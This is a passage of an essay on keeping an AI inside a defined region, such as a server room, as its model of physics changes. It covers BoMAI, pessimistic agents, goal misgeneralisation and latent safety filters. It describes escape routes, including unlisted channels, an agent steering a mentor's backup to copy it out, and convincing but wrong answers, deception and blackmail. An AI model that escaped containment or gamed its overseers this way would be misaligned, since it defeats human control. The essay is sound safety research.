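BoMAI's designers need to define the room, although BoMAI itself doesn't. Their design surrounds a glass chamber with a Faraday cage and layers of concrete and near-vacuum. They assume that information can cross space only as waves in matter, packets of matter, light or gravitational waves. From this and some assumptions about what an unaided human body can do, they argue that a room could keep the information leaving it during an episode below any chosen number of bits. The argument fails if information can also leave through a channel they haven't listed, as radio signals could have left a brick room built before anyone knew of radio.

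BoMAI's walls can be less strict than a limit on escaping information would require. BoMAI has a motive to use a leak only if its action affects something outside and the effect comes back and changes the reward before the episode ends. Heat that escapes through the wall and changes nothing in the room doesn't increase BoMAI's reward, so BoMAI has no reason to use the heat as a signal.

A loop that nobody knew about would completely undermine the theorem. The true model of the world would not be benign, and the Space Requirements Assumption would then require it to use more space than itself, which is impossible. A BoMAI that discovered the loop would also have a reason to use it and no rule against it. An AI with the rule "no information gets out" could at least apply that rule to the new channel. In this respect, leaving the boundary undefined is worse than defining it badly, though builders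 could use both methods together.

The boundary also appears in the definition of "benign", which depends on which features of the world are outside the room. Cohen and colleagues assume, without exploring the question, that there is a clear answer to what the state of the real world is. This assumption is less of a problem here than in a containment rule. If new physics made "outside" meaningless, people could no longer say what the theorem guaranteed, but BoMAI would choose its actions exactly as before.

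### An agent that avoids what has never happened

BoMAI relies on its single most probable model and can go wrong if that model ties reward to the wrong thing. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, propose an agent that consults many models and plans for the worst of them. This agent needs no sealed room, and because it also needs no list of things to avoid, the builders wouldn't have to define the region for it.

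The agent ranks its models by probability and takes them from the top until together they account for more than some share $\alpha$ of its belief, such as 95%. Call this set $\mathcal{M}_\alpha$. Let $V_\nu^\pi$ be the reward it expects from following a policy $\pi$ if the model $\nu$ is true, with later rewards counting for less. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_\alpha} V_\nu^{\pi}.$$

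Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also has a mentor. The agent lets the mentor act if every policy has a worst case of zero, and sometimes if the mentor seems likely to do much better than the agent's own worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of it asking for help falls to zero.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. An event $E$ is any set of situations, each consisting of the agent's past actions and observations together with its next action. Let $\mu$ be the true model, and let $\mu_E$ be a variant that matches it exactly until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before $E$ happens, both models fit the evidence equally well. If $\mu_E$ is among the models the agent consults, any action that causes $E$ has a worst case of zero, so the agent will choose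 something else or let the mentor decide.

If $w(\mu_E)$ is the initial probability of the gloomy model, the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own action is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

If the gloomy model starts with a probability of one in a million, a guarantee of 99% requires $\alpha = 0.99999999$. Cohen and Hutter suggest that the mentor could act alone for a while at the start, which would make the true model more probable. That helps, but it doesn't change the ratio between $\mu_E$ and $\mu$, which depends on how complicated $E$ is. If checking for $E$ adds 20 bits to the program, and each bit halves a model's initial probability, the gloomy model stays about a million times less probable than the true one.

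### Is leaving the region such an event?

Cohen and Hutter don't discuss containment regions, but their definition of an event is broad enough to include leaving one. The event would be the set of all situations in which the agent's next command would move its program out of the server room. The definition only requires that there exist a program that can tell which situations belong to the set, within the time and memory limits that apply to the agent's models. Nobody has to write the set down or recognise the event when it happens.

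These situations consist of actions, observations and rewards, so they stay the same when the agent changes its model of physics. The agent would also be cautious about the crawl space. If nothing it controls has ever been above the ceiling tiles, going above the tiles and going above the concrete are both unprecedented, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent would do neither. This matches the suggestion, drawn from Field's account of reference, that an AI should enter only places that are inside on every reading.

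The event is harder to check if leaving depends on facts the agent hasn't observed, such as whether a technician left a cable plugged in. One could then define the event as any command with more than a 1% chance of moving the program out. But a program that checks for this has to predict what happens in the whole building, so it may be too slow to qualify, and the gloomy model that contains it may be extremely improbable.

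The guarantee for an event also ends once the event has happened. If movers take the server to another building, leaving the room is no longer unprecedented. Leaving it a second time still would be, so the agent would avoid that because of a different gloomy model. But every action is unprecedented under some description, such as "answering the thousand-and-first question", and an agent that took all such descriptions seriously would leave everything to the mentor. In practice, the agent would avoid only events that are simple enough for their gloomy models to be in $\mathcal{M}_\alpha$. The mentor would gradually rule out the gloomy models of harmless events by answering question after question without disaster.

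One of Cohen and Hutter's examples shows a gap in this protection. A mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns a reward of 1 while tails earns 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it learns to choose heads more than half the time. An outside observer testing the choices for bias therefore becomes 99% sure that they are biased, which would probably never have happened if the mentor had made every choice. The safety theorem still holds, so when the agent is very pessimistic, the mentor almost always makes the choice that pushes the observer's confidence past 99%.

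The theorem therefore covers only the last step towards an event. Cohen and Hutter say a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably avoid a catastrophe if people trust the mentor not to cause it. But the mentor may be safe only in the situations mentors usually face. The agent could gradually change the server's contents, without sending anything out itself, until the mentor's routine backup took a copy of the agent's program out of the room. The theorem doesn't imply that the agent would aim for this, but it doesn't rule it out.

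Pessimism may help with the confusion over BoMAI's memory cell. Cohen and Hutter consider an agent that isn't sure whether its reward depends on what someone types at a keyboard or on how satisfied its operators are. An ordinary agent might seize the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent considers both models and expects no more reward than the less favourable one predicts. For seizing the keyboard, that prediction is low because the operators would not be satisfied. Cohen and Hutter call this argument informal and don't claim that it settles the matter.

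### Answers still leave with the operator

An Oracle AI is useful only if somebody acts on its answers, and BoMAI's operator will eventually open the door and do so. BoMAI has no reason to aim for or avoid any particular effect outside. If two answers would each earn a reward of 70, and one would lead to a disaster a week later, BoMAI's algorithm picks between them arbitrarily. The operator can also only reward answers that seem convincing, so BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing whether or not it is right.

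A commenter in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a forum discussion of the proposal, gives the example of an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, BoMAI will say no, because an operator who rushes to hospital ends the episode and BoMAI gets no reward for the remaining steps. Cohen replies that people can give BoMAI only tasks that an operator can reward without leaving, such as giving an answer that sounds plausible. The builders could remove this incentive by having BoMAI answer only at the last step, when the operator's departure would not reduce its reward, but a plausible answer could still be wrong.

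Cohen and colleagues argue that deception of this kind isn't dangerous because BoMAI isn't trying to achieve anything outside, so people can experiment until the answers improve. For example, if a proposal is faulty, a team of operators can ask BoMAI for the best argument that its next proposal will fail. This is a good reply if people can repair the damage from the first faulty answer, but it doesn't help if that answer is a design for something they can't undo.

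They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. But it could cause that damage only through the operator, who could go home and do nothing if they suspected this. This makes open threats less worrying, but an operator who doesn't know an answer is harmful has no reason to avoid acting on it.

### Tasks that take longer than an episode

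Some of the most valuable tasks, such as finding a treatment that works, take months to check, and an operator in a sealed room can't wait that long. In the forum discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, points out that BoMAI gives answers that look good to a human but may not be good. He expects that people who relied on it would soon fall behind others with less restricted AI advisers.

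Cohen suggests using later evidence to set BoMAI's reward. After reading BoMAI's answer, the operator would make a prediction about a randomly chosen question and then leave. People would later score the prediction against what happened, and that score would be BoMAI's reward. This would give BoMAI a reason to change the outside world unless its models treated the facts that settle the question as independent of its answer. Cohen presents this as an old idea he isn't confident about, and it again depends on the AI having the right beliefs about its reward.

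*MONA* (2025) offers a more practical way to combine short horizons with long tasks. It trains an agent to maximise only the reward for its next step, to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps to set up. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. An overseer provides the foresight by rewarding each step for how good it seems for the long run, without waiting to see the result.

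This partly answers the objection about long tasks, because an agent could complete a long project as a series of approved steps. Its training would not reward it for using one step to set up a payoff outside the region ten steps later. But the overseer has to notice when a step leads out of the region, so a person must know where the region ends even if the AI doesn't, and the project is limited by how far ahead that person can see. The argument also covers only what this training rewards, and a model might have acquired longer-term aims in earlier training.

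### Algorithms nobody can run

Nobody could run either BoMAI or a general pessimistic agent. To meet its assumptions, BoMAI has to simulate the entire world and a huge number of alternatives. It also has to compare every possible sequence of actions in an episode. With just two options at each of 100 steps, there are about $10^{30}$ sequences.

Cohen and colleagues reply that theory often comes first. Minimax, an idealised method for playing games perfectly, came long before the program AlphaZero. In the forum discussion, Cohen expects practical versions to replace the exhaustive search with a selective one, and says people would then have to check whether the approximation had made the agent unsafe. The features that make BoMAI myopic would be easy to keep in a practical system, because ending an episode when a door opens is simple. The prior would be much harder to keep, because current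 neural networks don't have a separate within-episode memory that builders could penalise.

BoMAI's theorem also guarantees only that the agent's model is benign from some unknown point on, so it doesn't guarantee that the model is benign in any particular episode. One commenter argues that trial and error would eventually give much the same result without any special prior. Each time BoMAI acted on a false belief about its reward, the resulting prediction would be wrong and the belief would lose probability, so BoMAI could act on such beliefs only finitely many times. Cohen answers that he wanted a proof that doesn't rely on dangerous behaviour in the meantime, since each of those trials could be an attempt to tamper with something outside the room.

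Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument for the early episodes. BoMAI should learn quickly that it gets no more reward once the door opens, and the mentor can demonstrate this repeatedly. Planning in detail for the outside world requires much more knowledge, and BoMAI never observes that world directly. The argument is plausible for an agent that starts with no knowledge, as BoMAI does, but it would be much weaker for a language model, which has already been trained on a great deal of text about the outside world.

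## Teach the boundary by training: what experiments show

Language models have read about the outside world, which would be a drawback in BoMAI but helps builders who want an AI to understand what a room is. These builders could train the AI until it stays in the right region, without defining that region in writing.

The 2012 paper describes a simple version of this idea, in which a machine on slow wheels gets a reward for staying within limits until it learns the concept. The present-day version starts with a language model that can already explain what a server room is and trains it to stay inside one.

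The best argument for training is that people learn what a room is in much the same way. Children learn it without being given a definition, and those who grow up to study quantum field theory can still recognise a room. Examples can also teach a machine things that its designers would never think to write down. A machine that has practised in a thousand buildings might treat a false ceiling sensibly even if no rule mentions ceilings.

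Any finite set of examples fits many different concepts, and the builders can't see which one the model has learned. Even a model that has learned the right concept must recognise when it has reached the boundary, and not cross it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models under test had acted on real systems outside the test.

Armstrong once suggested that an ontological crisis and a failure outside the training environment may be the same problem. In both cases, an AI has learned to respond to regular features of its surroundings, and then those features go missing, either because the AI has moved somewhere new or because it has discovered that they were never what it took them for. If he is right, we can learn something about an AI that revises its physics by testing an agent in an unfamiliar maze.

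Practice in many mazes prepares an agent for new inputs, but it isn't clear that it also prepares the agent for a change in its own concepts. An agent in a new maze processes new inputs with the same network, whereas an AI that revises its ontology may process the same inputs as before in a different way.

### Coins, cheese and corners

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe the best-known experiments on this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end.

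Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. In their formal definition, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is the probability of the agent's path $\tau$ if it comes from an agent pursuing some goal, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is its probability if it comes from a mechanism without one. An agent misgeneralises if its reward is low and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$.

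An agent trained in a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner learned to go to the corner rather than to the cheese. Another agent, trained to find a yellow line in a maze, was then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape.

Two parts of a single agent can learn different concepts. In the CoinRun agents, Langosco and colleagues found that the component that chose moves had learned a direction, "move right", while the component that estimated future reward had learned a location. Builders who checked an AI's concept of the room only through its reward estimates might therefore approve a concept that doesn't control its movements.

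More varied training helps a lot. In CoinRun, randomly placing the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level, and the agent then found coins anywhere in it. The maze required more variation. As Langosco and colleagues gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, the agent kept using location as a shortcut until the region was quite large.

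A simple calculation shows why rare examples may not be enough. Suppose an agent scores 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner scores 0.99 on average. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible score may stop there. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a general version of this result and propose training on regret instead. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a maze $\theta$ is the difference between the best possible score and the policy's own:

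$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

For the agent that always goes to the corner, regret is 0 when the cheese is there and 1 when it isn't. An adversary that looks for mazes with high regret will therefore keep choosing ones where the cheese is somewhere else. If training brings the worst-case regret to within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score on any mixture of the available mazes.

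In the experiments, ordinary training failed in the corner maze until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere, while all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. The best one worked at every nonzero proportion tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it used a program that calculated the best possible score for each maze. In a more complicated game with keys and chests, one method that had to estimate this score did worse than ordinary training.

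Builders could use the same approach for a containment rule, with an adversary that generates buildings in which "behind the steel door" and "in the server room" are different places. But the guarantee covers only buildings the adversary can generate, and holds only if the reward is correct in all of them, including any with a crawl space. The builders also can't generate buildings that obey a physics nobody has discovered.

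An agent might instead work out the right concept after it arrives somewhere new. The follow-up paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised correctly to the coin when it kept learning in the test levels, without any information about reward there. This is closer to what an AI would have to do after an ontological crisis, but the result comes from one game, in which the coin looked the same throughout.

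### Forbidden regions inside a learned world model

Robotics researchers have come closer to testing a containment rule. A safety filter is a program that checks each action a robot is about to take and replaces it with a safer one if necessary. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents filters that work entirely inside a learned world model. The model turns camera images into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the situation, and predicts how each action will change that state.

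People label some of the images as failures, and a classifier $\ell$ learns to give the corresponding latent states $z$ a negative value. It does much the same job as the containment rule $r$, but for states that the model has learned by itself, so nobody has to list them. The filter also needs to know which states lead to failure whatever the robot does. If $z'_a$ is the predicted state after action $a$, it learns a function that satisfies

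$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z'_a)\Big\}.$$

$V$ is negative if the robot is already in a forbidden state or can't avoid entering one.

The first test was a simulated car that had to stay out of a circle with a radius of half a metre. Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 2,000 random drives. From 250 starting positions where a perfect driver could stay safe, the filter kept the car out of the circle 240 times. A filter given the car's exact position and the true laws of motion did so 246 times. In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The filter cut failures from 36% to 20% in 50 trials, and in one example it predicted the fall 14 steps before the blocks had fallen.

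A learned boundary can therefore be nearly as good as an exact one in familiar conditions. Nakamura and colleagues also used a real robot arm to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them, and the filter still worked with bags and backgrounds of new colours. But they say such a filter can only assure people that the robot will try to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". When they trained a model on drives that never turned right, its filter classified failure as unavoidable in positions where the car could escape only by turning right.

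That mistake was on the safe side, but *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a dangerous one. The world model's training data had no examples of a car entering a certain forbidden rectangle. The model predicted that a car driving in would suddenly appear in a safe place outside. A filter that relies on this prediction would not stop the car. An AI that had never left its server room could make the same error by predicting that it would still be in the room after copying itself elsewhere.

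Seo and colleagues deal with this by training several networks to predict the next state and treating strong disagreement between them as a failure. They tested the method on a robot that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The robot failed in 41% of trials without a filter, 30% with the ordinary filter and 20% with theirs. But with their filter it also ran out of time in 8% of trials, up from 1%.

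In another test, the car's training data contained no failures, only 1,000 drives that stayed within two lines. The filter used its own uncertainty to infer the forbidden area beyond them, much as Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids what has never happened. Its average accuracy on safe and unsafe states was 94%. A filter that checked only whether the predicted state looked unfamiliar reached 77%, because the world model tends to predict familiar-looking states even in strange situations.

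### What the model throws away

A learned model can also lose the boundary by giving the same latent state to a safe situation and an unsafe one, because a filter that uses only the latent state must then treat them alike. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how many safe actions a filter must refuse as a result. It groups similar latent states and actions into cells, and defines the overlap as the share of safe actions that fall into a cell with at least one unsafe action. If 200 out of 1,000 safe actions do, the overlap is 20%, and a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least 20% of the safe actions to catch every unsafe one.

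They compared three designs on a navigation task with a ball, a block and a small camera image:

- a classifier trained on top of a finished world model;
- a world model that learns to predict safety along with everything else;
- a separate network that learns only about safety, directly from the camera image.

The separate network had the lowest overlap. With the same limit on missed hazards, its filter blocked the fewest safe actions and let the ball reach the most goals.

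Mootz and colleagues don't discuss ontology change, but the separate network has a further advantage when the AI's ontology changes. The network recognises the boundary using only the camera image and the proposed action, so revising the AI's world model doesn't change the network. However, it can't use anything the camera doesn't record. If the two identical server rooms look the same to the camera, the separate network will also confuse them, and it won't learn about a new kind of radio wave when the AI does.

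Builders may not have to choose the forbidden states in advance. In *AnySafe* (2025), the user gives the robot a picture of what to avoid, and the filter forbids every latent state that is similar enough to it. This is a working example of reference by pointing, and it makes the qua problem concrete, because the world model's training determines which similarities count. Given a picture of an open door, the filter might forbid all open doors, only that particular door, or anything painted the same colour.

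### When the physics changes after training

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested a change in the laws of motion by training a world model on 1,500 simulated drives and then adding a slippery zone where the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The networks that predict the next state had all been trained on the old drives, so their predictions still agreed but were all wrong. Filters that relied on this agreement, or on the consistency of the safety estimates, let the car hit an obstacle.

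Cao and Bansal compare each prediction with what the camera shows a moment later. If the latent state they predicted is $\hat z$ and recent errors suggest that the truth lies within a distance $q$ of it, they use the worst safety value in that range:

$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\|z-\hat z\| \le q} V(z).$$

When the car entered the slippery zone, the errors grew, $q$ grew with them, and the filter steered the car away in time. A run of accurate predictions makes the filter less conservative again.

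This is good evidence that an AI can respond safely to a surprise before understanding it. But Cao and Bansal set the filter's upper limit on $q$ using ordinary drives, and their guarantee assumes that new drives resemble those. A large enough change in physics could put the true state beyond that limit. More importantly, the car never revised its model. The obstacle looked the same as before and had the same place in the latent space, so the experiment tests a rule whose concepts still apply when the model's predictions are wrong. It doesn't test the crisis that de Blanc describes, in which a new model may predict better but lack the concepts the rule uses.

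### Is there a coherent space inside?

If an AI has a single consistent map of its surroundings, the builders can hope to attach a rule to that map. They may be unable to do this if the AI has only a large collection of habits that work on familiar routes, because it may contain nothing that corresponds to the room.

Early evidence for a map came from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They gave Llama 2 models the names of places, recorded the networks' internal activity and looked for weighted sums of it that would give the latitude and longitude. For places around the world, the best sums accounted for about 90% of the variation. The fit was much worse within New York City, and it was also worse for countries they had left out when fitting. Such a fit shows that the information is present, but doesn't prove that the model uses it. Locating a wall would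 also take far more precision than knowing roughly where cities are.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks trained on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi rides had learned a coherent street map. Almost every turn the networks suggested was legal. But the map the researchers reconstructed from these suggestions contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over others. Occasional forced detours made the networks trained on efficient routes fail much more often. Those trained on random routes handled detours better, presumably because they had seen more of the city.

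An AI in a server room could have the same defect. It might correctly predict what lies behind every door it normally uses, yet have a map that wrongly connects the storeroom to the street. A rule based on that map would work until a locked door forced the AI to take another route.

*Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) gives a general reason to expect this. A state can contain everything needed to predict future observations but not everything needed to choose between actions. A model that merges the two identical server rooms is an extreme case. Kim also points out that a model trained only by watching may learn which events go together without learning what its own actions would cause.

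In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets in millions of simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict them accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. They got strange formulas instead of Newton's law, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. The network had apparently learned to predict orbits without learning the law that governs them.

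In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu and colleagues (2026) replied by changing the training so that the network predicted positions as continuous numbers and trained on slightly noisy data. It learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a whole ellipse and represented forces instead, as Newton had.

This is a small but direct demonstration that good predictions don't settle an AI's ontology. An ellipse and a force can yield the same orbit, and how much of the past the network could use determined which one it represented. The result also counts against the idea that these networks can't learn physics at all. In the survey *From Perception to Action*, Felicia, Bryant and colleagues (2026) at the company AtlasPro AI assert that language models have no internal model of three-dimensional structure or physical dynamics.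 They report no experiment of their own to support this, and Gurnee and Tegmark's results make such a general claim hard to accept. But the taxi networks show that a map can be real and still be unreliable in places, and a containment rule depends on the map being accurate in those places.

### Abrupt changes and lasting concepts

Even a coherent concept is useful only while the AI keeps it. Small networks can change how they solve a problem during training, and the change may show in their answers only late and suddenly. In 2022, Power and colleagues described networks that first memorised the answers to arithmetic problems and much later, within a short stretch of training, began to solve new ones. They called this grokking. Nanda and colleagues examined such a network in 2023 and found that the new method had been forming gradually well before its answers to new problems improved.

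A network can also rearrange its concepts without further training, while its weights stay fixed. In *In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park and colleagues (2025) placed ordinary words on a grid and gave a Llama model long lists of words produced by random steps from one square to the next. The model's internal activity grouped the words by meaning at first, but once the list was long enough, it reorganised fairly suddenly to match the grid. Freezing an AI's weights may therefore not keep its concept of the room stable during a long conversation.

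There is also evidence that a model's concepts last through further training. Kissane and colleagues (2024) decomposed the internal activity of three language models into features, and found that the same features still described two of the models after they had been trained to chat. This is encouraging for a rule attached to a feature like "in the server room", but because of the exception, builders would have to check the feature after every round of training.

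Different networks may arrive at similar concepts independently, which Huh and colleagues (2024) call the Platonic representation hypothesis. They found that larger and more capable image and text models tend to be more alike in which things they represent as similar, though they were still far from fully alike. Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, found a way to translate one text model's internal codes into another's without any matched pairs of examples. Their best translations scored 0.92 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This is the nearest thing so far to de Blanc's map $\phi$ for large learned models. But both models had learned from human text, so their ontologies were probably close to begin with.

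Work by Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) suggests that the convergence is weaker than it looks. They point out that larger networks can get higher similarity scores merely because they are larger. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent agreement about overall structure disappeared. The models still agreed about which items are close neighbours, but not about how far apart they are. If that held for places, a new model might still represent the server as next to the rack but lose the 5 metres between a bolt and the edge of the region.

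Kumar and colleagues (2025) show that two networks can behave the same way but be organised very differently inside. They started with networks that each draw one picture, which had evolved as people on a website repeatedly chose the images they liked. They then trained other networks in the usual way to draw exactly the same pictures. In an evolved network that drew a skull, changing a single connection could open and close the skull's mouth. The conventionally trained network had no such separate parts, and changes to it distorted the whole image. A builder could attach a rule about the mouth to the evolved network but would struggle to find a place for it in the trained one. These networks are tiny, so it is hard to say how far the contrast extends to large models.

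None of these experiments tests a system that revises its model of fundamental physics while obeying a spatial rule. The robots had rules about forbidden states, but their world models stayed fixed while they moved. Park's model rearranged its concepts but had no rule that depended on them. Liu's networks represented the same orbits in two different ways, but each network learned one representation from the start, and none had to translate a boundary defined in terms of ellipses into one defined in terms of forces.
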